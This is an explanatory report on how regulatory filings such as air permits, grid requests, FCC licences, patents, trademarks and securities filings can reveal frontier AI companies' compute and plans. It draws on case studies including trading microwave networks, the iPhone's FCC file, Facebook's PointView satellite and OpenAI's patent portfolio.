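# Using regulatory filings and public records to monitor frontier AI development

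## What public records exist and what an observer wants to learn from them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies choose what to publish about their plans and equipment, but they depend on very large industrial sites whose developers need permits, electricity and money. To get these, developers have to give written information about the site to an air regulator, a grid operator or investors, and much of it is public. Researchers, journalists and neighbours of the sites read it to work out who is building what.

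Compute, the processing capacity needed to train and run the models, ties them to the sites. A model learns from very large amounts of data during training, and people use the finished model during deployment. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) contrasts compute with the other two technical ingredients of AI, data and algorithms. People can share data and algorithms easily, which makes both hard to control, but compute is physical. Large-scale training often takes thousands of specialised chips in a building that draws a great deal of power, and outsiders can detect that.

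Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that keeps a database of AI data centres, counts a group of nearby buildings as one data centre if they run AI chips and share a hardware owner or an operator. The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the capital cost at about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which is the power drawn by the computers alone. Projects this expensive involve lenders, utilities and several levels of government, all of which ask for documents.

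### Seven kinds of record

None of the seven types of public record exists to monitor AI, and disclosure laws written for AI are recent and still few. Air regulators track emissions and grid operators track load, so the filing thresholds are in tons of pollutant or megawatts, not numbers of chips. The rules below are American unless another country is named, because most of the sites that outsiders have studied are in the United States.

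Anyone who transmits by radio needs a spectrum licence, except when using low-power devices such as Wi-Fi routers. Under the U.S. Code's *License for radio communication or transmission of energy* (2020), licensing is meant to keep the channels under federal control while letting people use them for limited periods without owning them. Applications become public within days. For example, the Federal Communications Commission's notice *Accepted for Filing* (2026), issued on 21 January, covers applications received from 12 January onwards. Most entries give the applicant's name, the town, the coordinates and the frequency. Data centres send their traffic mainly through fibre-optic cable, so an observer can learn less from these licences about AI than about phone companies and others that depend on radio.

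Air permits are far more useful for monitoring AI. A data centre normally needs one for its backup diesel generators, and also for gas turbines if the operator makes its own power. Under a part of the Clean Air Act called New Source Review, the owner must get permission before construction, so that the state can check that the air will stay within federal limits. The strictness of the review depends on how much the equipment could emit, even if it will actually emit less. Sources above certain thresholds are "major" and the rest are "minor". An owner can bring a large site below the threshold by accepting an enforceable limit, for instance on running hours. Gibson Dunn's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource for Data Centers* calls such a site a synthetic minor source. Rives (2026), in *Air permits for data centers heated topic ahead of EPA rule revision*, reports that developers often take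 the minor route because approval is faster.

Before the state decides on a permit, federal rules that go back to 1973 require it to advertise the proposed permit, let people inspect the owner's information and the state's analysis, and take comments for 30 days. A typical notice contains the permit number, the facility's name and address, and a contact, according to the EPA's *Minor New Source Review Program Air Permitting Public Participation Requirements* (2026). The permit application contains more detail. Epoch AI's researchers use these files to learn the number and capacity of the backup generators, and often also find blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the facility's owner.

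Observers may lose some of this information. The EPA document is a proposal, which the agency's head signed on 1 July 2026, to drop the federal notice requirement for minor sources and leave the matter to the states. Comments closed on 21 August. Ohio, which takes comments for 30 days on all its New Source Review permits, supports the change and says it could carry on as before. Daly (2026) reports in *EPA proposal could leave the public in the dark* that Mike Koerber, a former deputy director of the EPA's air quality office, fears people in other states will be "kept completely in the dark". A separate proposal from May, summarised in the SBA Office of Advocacy's *EPA Proposes Revisions to New Source Review Permit Regulations* (2026), would let developers build the parts of a site that emit nothing before they hold an air permit. If both take effect, observers will learn less from air permits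 in some states, and in many cases the permits will come later relative to the first building work.

Cities and counties issue building permits and zoning decisions to keep structures safe and land use orderly. These records typically give an address, an applicant and a plan of the buildings. Many local governments post them online, though practice varies widely. Local newspapers are sometimes the quickest way to find a site. *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*, by Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, describes finding sites through local reporters who had attended county commission meetings.

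An interconnection request is an application to connect a large power user or a power plant to the grid. The developer states how much power it wants, where and from when, and the grid operator studies whether the lines can carry it and what upgrades would cost. Cleanview could download public queues for power plants but found none for data centres. This is partly because the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) long avoided asserting authority over how power users connect, and in some regions utilities still handle these requests through one-off study agreements. In June 2026 FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify or revise their rules. According to White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*, it also directed them to post searchable data on specific large loads before those loads connect. The orders define a large load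 as 50 megawatts or more, so the data could omit many mid-sized sites. The preliminary proposal, as FERC describes it, set the threshold at 20.

A request to connect a data centre to the grid does not commit anyone to build it. In August 2026, about 300 data centres of 75 megawatts or more were going through the Texas grid operator's study process. Walton (2026) reports that the operator planned to audit hundreds of proposals before it let connections resume.

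Procurement law in most countries requires public bodies to put purchases of equipment or building work out to tender. They must invite bids openly and later announce the winner, so that suppliers can compete and taxpayers can check the price. The invitation appears before the purchase and usually states what the body wants, how much and by when. The award notice adds the supplier and often the price. Private companies don't have to invite bids publicly, so observers can learn little from tenders about American AI companies, but more about countries where state bodies buy the chips.

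Applying for a patent is voluntary. Inventors apply to get exclusive rights, which generally last 20 years and are valid only in the countries that grant them, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. In return, they must describe how the invention works. WIPO's *Protecting your Inventions Abroad* says international applications are published as soon as possible after 18 months from the first filing. The United States also publishes after 18 months, but the USPTO's *Requests for Nonpublication* (2022) says an applicant can prevent this by certifying, on the day of filing, that it has not sought and will not seek a patent anywhere else that requires publication at 18 months. The application then stays secret unless the office grants the patent, and even a published application is not evidence that anyone will build the invention.

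Securities filings exist to protect investors. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must first file a prospectus (Form S-1) on its business, finances and risks, and then report every quarter. These requirements don't apply to a company that stays private. The prospectus can appear late because the SEC, the securities regulator, reviews drafts in private. Its *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* allows this as long as the company publishes everything at least 15 days before the road show, the round of meetings at which it pitches the shares. Cleanview called quarterly filings and investor presentations a "goldmine" for information on data centres, because they often gave the exact megawatts and the timing of each phase. The best came from "neoclouds", younger companies that rent out AI chips.

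### From a filing to an answer

An observer of frontier AI wants to know who is building how much compute, where, by when, and for what use, and how capable the resulting models will be. Location is the easiest of these to find because nearly every permit includes an address.

It is harder to learn who is involved in a site, because there may be three parties: the company that applied for the permit, the owner of the chips, and the AI company that rents them. The applicant is often a holding company with an unfamiliar name, so analysts identify the real owner from other documents or from the look of the buildings. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched satellite images for cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. The tenant may still be unknown, because OpenAI and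 Anthropic rent from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and the arrangement for a given site is often secret.

To get from a permit to an amount of compute takes a short calculation. Take an imaginary site with a permit for 50 diesel generators of 3 megawatts each, 150 megawatts in all. Using Epoch AI's ratios, an analyst would reason as follows:

- Facility power is what the whole site draws, cooling included. If the generators can carry the whole site, it is 150 megawatts.
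- IT power = facility power / peak PUE, where peak PUE is the ratio of the two capacities. Epoch AI's default is 1.2 for giants such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else, which gives 125 or 107 megawatts.
- Number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × 1.74), where 1.74 allows for the rest of the server and other IT equipment. With chips that draw 1 kilowatt each, the site holds about 72,000 or 62,000.
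- If each chip has 2.5 times the peak performance of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, the site has about 180,000 or 154,000 H100-equivalents. This unit expresses mixed hardware as the number of H100s with the same peak performance.

Only the 150 megawatts came from the permit. The chip model is usually a guess based on what the owner had bought about three months before the site opened, so misidentifying the owner also distorts the estimate of computing power. The least reliable step is the first, which infers the site's power from its backup generators. If the generators back up only half the site, the true figure is twice as high, a much larger error than the gap between the two PUE values. Epoch AI has found that backup capacity is sometimes far below peak power, and increasingly so at the largest AI data centres. Simply counting generators will therefore tend to understate the power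 of the largest sites, which matter most.

The construction dates in a filing are plans. Microsoft paused work on the second phase of its Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin in January 2025, and the permit for a phase like that doesn't show whether work is under way. Analysts therefore check schedules against satellite images, which show when crews clear the land and finish the roofs.

An observer can't answer the last two questions from public records. The same chips can train a model, run experiments or serve customers, and the generators behind them are identical in each case. Even if an observer knew that a site was for training, they couldn't calculate the total compute of a training run from a permit application. That total is the peak speed of the chips multiplied by the length of the run and by the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice, and companies don't include the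 length or the share in the application. One run may also use several sites.

Sastry and colleagues note that AI models' general performance improves predictably with more compute, and one of the policy options they list is using public information about compute to estimate developers' capabilities. They also point out that better algorithms get more from the same hardware, and that some specialised systems achieve impressive results with much less compute. Knowing a company's compute lets an observer make a rough guess about the general strength of its models, but it is weak evidence about any particular skill, including dangerous ones.

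### Five yardsticks for a record

Lead time is the time between a record becoming public and the event it concerns. In November 2025 Georgia's environmental regulator posted a notice about a data centre in Covington, near Atlanta. The following June a local activist, Maurice Carter, went to photograph the site, and a later drone flight showed that the developer had installed 36 of its 37 proposed backup generators without the air permit it needed. Rives presents this as a story about enforcement, but it also shows how useful a notice can be, because neighbours had about seven months' warning even though the developer did not wait for permission.

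Coverage is the share of all relevant sites, or of all compute, that a type of record captures. Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database held 46% of the world's AI compute (90% confidence interval: 30% to 79%). A year earlier the figure was 15%, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Both figures include sites that the researchers found through satellite images and company statements, so permits alone must cover less.

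A record's accuracy is how close it comes to the truth. To judge it, an observer needs ground truth, meaning an independent and reliable measurement, or at least a second source. For a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, a permit document listed a cooling-water flow that converts to about 212 megawatts of cooling. Epoch AI had estimated 210.5 megawatts by counting and measuring the fans in an aerial photograph.

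Specificity is the amount of usable detail in a record, and radio records have the most. In the FCC's January notice, T-Mobile's entry for a station near Prineville, Oregon, gives the station's coordinates to a tenth of an arcsecond, about three metres from north to south, and lists two exact frequencies. No air permit describes chips in nearly as much detail.

The fifth yardstick is how easily a company can conceal a fact, either by keeping it out of the record or by keeping readers from recognising it. Names are the easiest thing to hide. Meta has used a company called Wildcat LLC, and Cleanview found 312 pages on OpenAI's Stargate project in a Texas permit database under the name Longhorn Data Center. Someone who searched only for the names of AI companies could well have missed those pages.

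## Radio licences that exposed trading networks, phones and satellites

High-speed traders have built private radio networks between Chicago and New Jersey and generally keep the details to themselves. But they can't hide the routes, because almost every link needs a licence that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes public. In *Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York*, Laughlin, Aguirre and Grundfest (2013) used these licences to reconstruct 15 complete routes. In *A Bird’s Eye View of the World’s Fastest Networks*, Bhattacherjee, Aqeel and colleagues (2020) extended the history of these networks to 2020 and published their software.

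The traders pay for speed because prices in New Jersey follow prices in Chicago. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange runs its trading computers in Aurora, Illinois. Its most important product for these traders is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The big share exchanges have their computers in New Jersey, almost 1,200 km to the east. When the futures price moves, whoever gets the news to New Jersey first can trade shares before everyone else has adjusted.

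In early 2010 the fastest route was an optical fibre. Light travels about a third more slowly in glass than in air, and cables rarely run straight, so a chain of microwave towers can carry a signal faster than any cable. The Earth's curvature limits each hop between towers to roughly 70 km over flat ground. A network therefore needs about 20 hops or more, and its owner must tell the FCC where each hop begins and ends.

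### From tower coordinates to travel times

Bhattacherjee and colleagues worked in five steps:

1. They searched the FCC's database for business microwave licences within 10 km of the Aurora data centre and found 57 licence holders.
2. They dropped every holder with fewer than 11 licences. The route is more than 1,100 km long, so a network with so few towers would need hops of over 100 km, which work badly. That left 29 holders.
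3. For each licence they collected the coordinates of the towers, the frequencies, and the dates of grant and cancellation.
4. They joined links that shared a tower into a route, and added a short stretch of fibre at each end to connect the last tower to the data centre.
5. They divided the length of the route by the speed of light, *c*:

Travel time = (distance in air / *c*) + (distance in fibre / ⅔*c*)

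The straight line between Aurora and a data centre in Secaucus, New Jersey, is 1,186 km long. Light takes about 3.955 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) to cover it, and no network can be faster. On 1 April 2020 New Line Networks had the fastest route, at 3.962 milliseconds. The difference is the time light takes to travel about 2 km. Pierce Broadband was second, slower by 0.4 microseconds (millionths of a second), the time light takes to travel little more than 100 metres.

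The software can use grant and cancellation dates to redraw the map for any past day. New Line received 55 licences in 2015, and by 1 January 2016 its network ran from end to end. National Tower Company entered the competition through a purchase in 2013, shortened its route over the next two years, then cancelled 71 licences in 2017 and 2018 and disappeared from the map. Nine networks connected Aurora to Secaucus in April 2020.

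Laughlin and colleagues also used the licences to make a rough estimate of construction costs. The 15 routes in their study had 554 links, so at about $250,000 a link the traders must have spent at least $139 million. By the same calculation, the fastest networks were generally the cheapest to build, because having fewer hops makes a route both faster and less expensive.

A company's reasons for its network design are harder to work out from the licences. Webline Holdings was 10 microseconds slower than New Line on the Secaucus route, a large gap in this business, yet it survived for years. Its network had shorter hops, more alternative paths and lower frequencies, which rain disturbs less. Bhattacherjee and colleagues infer that traders value the network in bad weather, but they admit that this is partly speculation.

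The figures are precise, but the ranking is less certain because the 2020 calculation leaves out the delay that each radio model adds. FCC records list the models, but their delays are usually confidential. Jefferson Microwave had 22 towers on the Secaucus route and New Line had 25. If every tower added more than 1.4 microseconds, Jefferson would have been faster.

The names on licences also made networks hard to identify. Laughlin and colleagues reported that the licence holder is generally a company that exists to separate the route from its user, and found one route split among three such companies. The 2020 software treats each name as a separate network, so it could miss such a route entirely. Bhattacherjee and colleagues found hints of the real operators in some licence files but could not always verify them, and kept to the names in the database.

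The FCC's current rules, in the eCFR's *Records not routinely available for public inspection*, withhold maps of nationwide microwave networks as secret information affecting national defence. But the individual licences remain public, and they were enough to map the microwave links in the Chicago corridor.

### Checking the licences against share prices

A licence doesn't prove that a link works, because the holder may still be building it or may never switch it on. This case is unusually strong because Laughlin and colleagues could check the licences against the exchanges' own trading records.

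They obtained these records for 558 trading days between 27 April 2010 and 17 August 2012, with times accurate to the millisecond. On a typical day the futures price in Aurora rose about 10,000 times and also fell many times. After each change, the researchers looked at the market for SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, on the Nasdaq exchange in Carteret, New Jersey. For each millisecond from 30 milliseconds before the change to 30 after it, they counted the shares that traders added to or withdrew from their offers to buy and sell. Averaging thousands of these responses showed how long a price change in Aurora took to affect the market in Carteret.

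| Period | Fastest routes, from licences and company information | First response in the trading records |
|---|---|---|
| Before autumn 2010 | Older fibre, 7.25 to 7.95 ms | 7 to 8 ms |
| Autumn 2010 | New fibre, about 6.65 ms; first microwave route fully licensed | 6 to 7 ms |
| August 2012 | Perhaps half a dozen microwave routes in use; the licensed routes should take 4.2 to 5.2 ms | 3 to 4 ms |

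The response time fell by about 3 milliseconds in total. Laughlin and colleagues attribute the early part of the fall to Spread Networks' new cable and most of the rest to microwaves. They estimate, very roughly, that a firm working quickly could finish a route 6 to 12 months after it began applying for licences. Someone who read the FCC's database as the applications arrived could therefore have known about the change months before it affected the market.

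The last row of the table doesn't quite fit, because by 2012 some of the response came in less than the 3.93 milliseconds light takes to travel from Aurora to Carteret. Those trades cannot have been reactions to the news. Either some traders had learned to predict the futures price, or they were sending orders to both markets at prearranged times. Some of the 3 milliseconds may therefore have come from better prediction rather than faster networks, and the researchers could not fully separate the two. The trading records also combine every firm's activity, so they support the general picture but don't confirm the time of any one route.

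Even so, most public records are never tested nearly this well. Different institutions collected the licences and the trading records for different reasons, and both sources show the speed-up happening at the same time and being roughly the same size. Bhattacherjee, Aqeel and colleagues (2022), in *cISP*, later combined experiments on a working trading network with trading data from its end points and found that microwaves reliably beat fibre even in bad weather.

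Observers of AI have nothing as good as the trading records, which measured what the networks actually did. Epoch AI's check in Omaha only compared two sources on the same cooling equipment. An equivalent record for AI would show the calculations done inside the building, and no outsider has one.

### How Apple kept its phones out of the FCC's files

The FCC must also approve phones and other wireless devices before companies can sell them in the United States. Apple unveiled the first iPhone on 9 January 2007, more than five months before it went on sale. According to the transcript in All About Steve Jobs' *Macworld 2007* (2007), Jobs said that FCC approval would take a few months and that Apple would rather introduce the phone itself than let the FCC do it.

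The dates don't support the claim that nobody can hide a new phone from the FCC's public files, though people have repeated the remark as proof of it. Apple applied in early March, two months after the announcement, and the file stayed closed until the approval on 17 May. MacRumors' *3G iPhones and the FCC Myth* (2008) points out that this was only about six weeks before the launch. Without the January announcement, the same application would have given the public about six weeks' notice.

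They would not have learned much either. According to AppleInsider's *Apple iPhone receives FCC approval*, the user manual and photographs of the phone were to be withheld for a short time, and the circuit diagrams and parts list permanently. Ziegler (2007), who went through the file on the day of approval, found test results for the phone's radio bands, Bluetooth and Wi-Fi, but the best picture was a drawing of where the label would go. MacRumors' *iPhone Receives FCC Approval* (2007) reports that Apple had asked for a 45-day delay on the photographs. Counted from 17 May, that delay would have ended on 1 July, just after the launch.

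Companies have at least as much control today. Under current eCFR rules, an application for a device stays closed to the public until the approval takes effect, and the applicant can ask the FCC to postpone that date. The FCC's *Short Term Confidentiality Policy* (2018) then lets selected documents stay confidential for another 45 days, with a limited number of extensions. A company that plans ahead can therefore ensure that a device approval gives no advance notice of the product. These records are useful for confirming which radios a product contains, but they're a poor way to find out that it's coming.

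### The satellite company that turned out to be Facebook

Experimental licences look more promising because companies need them long before they have anything to sell. They let researchers test new radio equipment on a wide range of frequencies, as long as the tests don't interfere with other users. The FCC's *Promoting Expanded Opportunities for Radio Experimentation and Market Trials* (2010) reports that experiments in the early 1990s led to a new band for mobile phone services. But by 2010 the FCC was deciding almost 1,500 experimental applications a year, and it gives only a handful of success stories, so an observer can't tell from this how often a test leads to a service.

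In April 2018 a company called PointView Tech applied for an experimental licence to operate a small satellite, Athena. It wanted to find out whether satellites could provide broadband on very high frequencies in places without good internet access. PointView had no named directors or shareholders. IEEE Spectrum's *Facebook May Have Secret Plans to Launch a Internet Satellite* nevertheless connected it to Facebook within about a week, mostly from public documents:

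- PointView used the same corporate agent in Delaware as other Facebook subsidiaries.
- The lawyer who filed the application had written earlier FCC applications for Facebook.
- The application placed a back-up antenna at a business park in Northridge, Los Angeles, where Facebook had reportedly leased office space.
- Facebook was advertising jobs in Northridge that required knowledge of satellites and of the same type of radio.

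PointView's application referred to a letter it had sent the FCC in July 2016, but the company did not register in Delaware until April 2017, so someone else must have started the project.

Many unrelated companies share an agent or a law firm, so those clues are weak. The address is much better evidence, and PointView had to include it because the FCC needs to know where a transmitter is. Facebook ignored IEEE Spectrum's questions but admitted in July that Athena was its satellite. By then, Wired had used freedom-of-information requests to obtain emails between Facebook and the FCC, according to *Here's Why Facebook Is Thinking About Launching a Satellite Into Orbit* (Morris, 2018).

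PointView hid the technology more successfully. The public version of its application described the radio links in detail, including their power levels, but left out the satellite's lasers, an important part of the design. In early 2019, IEEE Spectrum's *Facebook’s Plans for Space Lasers Revealed* inferred from other public documents that PointView probably planned to use lasers. The company confirmed this in June 2019, when it filed a less heavily redacted version. PointView Tech's *Application Narrative* (2019) mentions a camera that sends images over "optical links", but still has blanks elsewhere. The redaction had kept the lasers out of the public file for more than a year.

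FCC rules make such secrecy easy to obtain. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Experimental report*, the agency withholds certain reports by holders of experimental licences on request, unless the public interest requires otherwise. The agency also does not have to rule on a confidentiality request straight away. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), it could wait until somebody asked to see the material, which stayed closed in the meantime. A company with a weak claim to secrecy may therefore keep its material closed simply because nobody has asked to see it.

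Readers can also overinterpret an experimental application. IEEE Spectrum suggested that Facebook might soon join SpaceX in the race to deliver internet from orbit, and noted that this would take thousands of satellites. PointView had applied to test only one, for about two years. The application gave a launch date of early 2019, which was also doubtful because the FCC had still not decided on the application that January.

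### Data centres on the ground and in orbit

Radio licences would reveal very little about AI data centres if used the way Laughlin and colleagues used them to map the traders' networks. Traders use microwaves because their messages are tiny, about two bits for each piece of trading news, and a delay of a microsecond can cost them money. AI companies need to move enormous amounts of data, which microwave links do poorly. The 15 networks in the 2013 study could together carry about 3.4 gigabits per second, while fibre routes carry terabits.

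Copying a one-terabyte AI model from one data centre to another would take about 39 minutes over all 15 microwave networks at once, compared with 8 seconds over fibre at one terabit per second. Fibre needs no spectrum licence, and the chips inside a data centre also exchange data over cables. A radio mast at a data centre may well belong to a phone company and carry no AI traffic.

A data centre in orbit cannot be connected by fibre, and its operators need a radio link to control it. On 30 January 2026, SpaceX asked the FCC for permission to launch up to one million satellites as an "Orbital Data Center system". The following Monday, it merged with xAI, which develops the Grok models, according to *SpaceX files FCC plans for a million satellite data center network* (Çelebi, 2026). This makes the application a rare radio record of a frontier AI company's own computing plans.

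SpaceX's request for one million satellites is hard to take at face value. Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Seeks FCC Approval For One Million Satellites in Space* (2026) compares it with the 16,910 satellites then in orbit, a ratio of about 59 to 1. One million is also a maximum, so SpaceX could launch a small fraction of that number without breaking a promise.

The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), published on 4 February, gives the satellites' altitudes, from 500 to 2,000 km, and two frequency bands, but no figure for computing capacity. Most of the data would travel by laser between the satellites and through SpaceX's existing Starlink network, so even a complete list of the radio channels would reveal little about how much computing the system would do.

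The notice contains no start date either, but SpaceX's prospectus gives 2028. If the company keeps to that date, the application will have given the public about two years' warning, far more than the trading licences or the iPhone file did. Satellite operators normally have to meet FCC launch deadlines and post a bond that they can lose if they miss them. SpaceX asked to be excused from both requirements. If the FCC agrees, the company could hold a licence for a million satellites for years without having to launch any.

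## Patents and trademarks as signs of what is coming

A patent or trademark application reserves something the applicant may never use, like SpaceX's request for a million satellites. Companies often file before a product goes on sale so that a rival can't claim the invention or name first, and journalists and investors search the applications for hints. Patents can help an observer estimate how fast a whole field is improving. They are much worse for predicting when one company will release a product, and trademarks can be even worse.

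### Eighteen months of secrecy

Google's patent filing on the transformer, the design behind most language models, became public more than 17 months after the paper describing it. Google first filed in the United States on 23 May 2017, and *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) described the design on 12 June. The usual 18-month wait before publication ended on 23 November 2018, and the file opened to the public six days later, according to Google's Canadian patent record (2018).

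Most countries refuse a patent on anything the inventor has already published, so a company that wants both a patent and publicity files first and announces soon afterwards. Even a provisional filing starts the 18-month wait for publication. Google filed its full Canadian application exactly a year after the American one, and Canada did not grant the patent until October 2023.

Some applications stay secret for longer. An applicant can ask the USPTO not to publish, but doing so rules out patents in most other large markets. The government can also order secrecy. According to a patent office notice in the Federal Register (2025), the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order whenever the head of an interested agency believes that disclosure would harm national security. While the order lasts, the office neither publishes the application nor grants the patent. *Dubiously Constitutional,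 Partially Obsolete* (2026) explains that this power comes from the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which extended wartime rules into peacetime.

The Federation of American Scientists (2018) reported 5,792 secrecy orders in force in September 2018, the most in over two decades. *Your patent sucks*, a video about the orders, puts the current number at 6,543 and says that only 18 orders in fiscal 2025 went to inventors whose work had no government connection. Most of the inventions seem to have military uses, but in 2018 the government had not released its criteria, so outsiders couldn't tell how broadly the orders applied.

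### Estimating how fast a field improves

The strongest case for using patents as forecasts comes from Christopher Magee and his colleagues at MIT. Measuring technological progress directly is slow because someone has to collect decades of performance figures, such as how much energy a battery stores per kilogram. In *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, Benson and Magee (2015) looked for a faster method by taking 28 technologies whose improvement rates they had already measured and comparing those rates with features of the patents.

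Benson and Magee studied 28 technologies and found that those with recent, frequently cited patents improved faster. A measure combining how often and how soon other inventors cited a technology's patents had a correlation of 0.76 with its improvement rate. They reported that this measure could predict progress more than ten years ahead. MIT News lists optical and wireless communications among the fastest-improving of the 28.

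*Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data* (Triulzi, Alstott and Magee, 2020) found that the most reliable sign of a fast-improving field was that its patents cited central ones. A patent is central if many of the chains of citations between old and new patents pass through it. The centrality of the cited patents accounted for 64% of the variation in improvement rates. An analyst can look at the patents a new one cites as soon as it appears, without waiting years for others to cite it.

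Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, then applied the method to 5.08 million US patents from 1976 to 2015. They sorted the patents into 1,757 fields, each consisting of inventions that do the same job using the same scientific principles. They fitted a curve to 30 technologies with known improvement rates and used it to estimate the rest. In simplified form:

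Yearly improvement rate = exp(*a* + *b* × average centrality)

The numbers *a* and *b* come from the technologies with known rates. Because the formula is exponential, small differences in centrality change the estimated rate a lot. In the version that *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) uses, adding 0.1 to centrality multiplies the rate by about 1.7.

Estimated rates of improvement ranged from 1.9% a year for mechanical skin treatments, such as hair removal, to 228.8% for a type of network management software. More than 60% of fields improved by less than 12.5% a year, according to ITIF (2020), an American think tank. At 12.5%, performance doubles about every six years.

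A correlation of 0.8 with the known rates is impressive for a method that needs only citations, but those rates cover just 30 technologies, less than 2% of the fields. Software has the highest estimate but rarely has performance records that could confirm it, so the method may be least tested where it predicts the fastest change. Patenting habits also change, so the researchers who tried the method on hybrid corn ran it on two sets of patents, one ending in 2005 and the other in 2013.

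Knowing a field's exact rate of improvement would not be enough to predict when a product will be released. If a field improves by 50% a year, its technology will be ten times better in a little under six years, but an observer still wouldn't know which company will get there first, or whether that company will sell the result or use it privately.

Patents did give some early indication of developments in AI. *Inventing AI*, by IFI Claims, a company that sells patent data, reports that the patent class most important to generative AI had been on the company's list of the ten fastest-growing technologies for years while the field developed quietly. Someone who followed the list would have known that many companies were working on neural networks, but not that a chatbot would soon become famous.

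The boom that followed ChatGPT appeared late in the patent data. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and an application that a competitor first filed that day would normally have been published 18 months later, at the end of May 2024. WIPO (2026) confirms that patenting in generative AI accelerated as this delay ended, when the boom was already widely known.

Another problem with applying Magee's method to AI is that the patents Singh and colleagues studied end in 2015, two years before the transformer. Newer data would not fully solve this because some of the most influential AI research was never patented. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 but filed no patents of its own until mid-2022, so a patent citation network would have contained nothing from the company until then.

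### What OpenAI and Anthropic have patented

OpenAI and Anthropic still patent very little. In 2025 OpenAI had 27 US applications, Anthropic had seven, and xAI and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had none, according to IFI Claims figures in Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026). Samsung had 682 and Google 671. These figures probably count applications published in 2025, mostly filed between mid-2023 and mid-2024, because an application filed in December 2025 would not normally be published until mid-2027.

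The most detailed analysis is PatentVest's *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (July 2026). It found that OpenAI owned 69 patent families, each a group of filings on the same invention. OpenAI had filed 49 itself and acquired 16 with Rain, a chip start-up, and four with Rockset, a database company. PatentVest thinks the 69 families cover only about 35 different inventions, because OpenAI often files the same invention in several ways. Anthropic owned about 17 families but had originally filed only about one itself, for an agent that operates a computer. IBM had originally filed the oldest of Anthropic's families.

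Other patent totals differ widely. WIPO's *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity* lists 35 filings for OpenAI in late 2025, while GreyB's *OpenAI Patents* lists 140 patents, 46 of them granted. Lumenci's *Anthropic Patent Portfolio Analysis* lists 61 for Anthropic in September 2025. Much of the disagreement is probably because some sources count individual documents and others count patent families. By any of these counts, both companies have few patents for their size.

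Most of OpenAI's own patents cover things customers can see, such as editing text with ChatGPT, generating video, remembering a user's preferences, or clicking around a screen. One covers an automatic 50% discount for reusing the same input. PatentVest says none covers the design of a model, how it is initially trained, or methods for controlling its behavior. This seems slightly too strong, since PatentVest's own table lists six filings on training, scaling and safety.

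One of OpenAI's patents describes a training method in detail. A small model learns from hand-labelled recordings which clicks and keystrokes changed the screen. It then labels a huge amount of internet video, and a second model learns to operate a computer from the labelled video. OpenAI filed the application in April 2023, about two years before companies were competing over such agents, which makes it the closest thing to an early warning in the portfolio. But OpenAI's researchers had already published much the same method in June 2022, in a paper about playing Minecraft, so reading papers would have given an earlier warning, as it would have with the transformer.

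Product patents are even less useful for predicting launches. OpenAI filed patent applications for its writing tool Canvas three days before it appeared, and for its video generator Sora on 14 February 2024, the day before the announcement. Under the normal timetable, the Sora applications would have become public in August 2025, a year and a half after the announcement. Even if observers could have read the applications on the day of filing, they would have had only one to three days' notice.

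Because of the 18-month rule, most applications first filed after about June 2025 are still secret in December 2026. More than a dozen of OpenAI's patents have numbers ending in B1, the American code for a patent granted without the application being published first. The patent office either granted these patents before publication was due or kept the applications secret until it granted them.

Searching by product name doesn't work well either. Many of OpenAI's patents call its model a "generative response engine" and never mention ChatGPT. PatentVest found one application of OpenAI's own on chip packaging, which could interest someone tracking compute. Its number shows that the patent office published it in 2026, after OpenAI and Broadcom announced plans in October 2025 to build chips together.

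### Why companies keep training methods secret

Patenting a training method is often a bad deal because the developer has to describe it publicly. Competitors train their models in private, so the patent's owner would struggle to find out if one of them used the method. Competitors could also read the patent and look for a different way to get the same result. Features such as Canvas are easier to protect because anyone can see when a rival copies them.

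Patents can also be slow to obtain. Google's Canadian patent took more than five years from application to grant, and few training methods stay at the frontier that long. A trade secret protects a method from the first day, requires no application and can last indefinitely. Companies claim trade secret protection for figures in some air permits.

An employee may leak a secret method, or another company may discover it independently and be free to use it. Foley & Lardner's *Global AI Patent Surge* (2026) says trade secrecy is often the most natural protection for private training data, but warns that it is hard to enforce and advises adding contracts and technical limits on access.

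OpenAI also published important research on how models improve with scale, and on training them with human ratings of their answers, without applying for patents. Nobody can patent those ideas now. A missing patent may therefore mean that a company is hiding a method, has already published it, or has nothing to patent.

### The name GPT-5, two years early

A trademark protects a name, and an application to register one becomes public within days. OpenAI's application for "GPT-5" is dated 18 July 2023, and Best of AI had described its contents by 21 July. *OpenAI filed a trademark application for GPT-5*, an article on the news site Inquirer.net, suggested that the model might arrive soon. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, more than two years after applying. In between, it released several other models, including GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.5.

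Public statements by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, were better evidence at the time. The Inquirer.net article itself noted that he had denied the company was developing GPT-5. McKay's *OpenAI Files Trademark Application for GPT-5* quotes him as saying in June 2023, a month before the application, "We have a lot of work to do before GPT-5."

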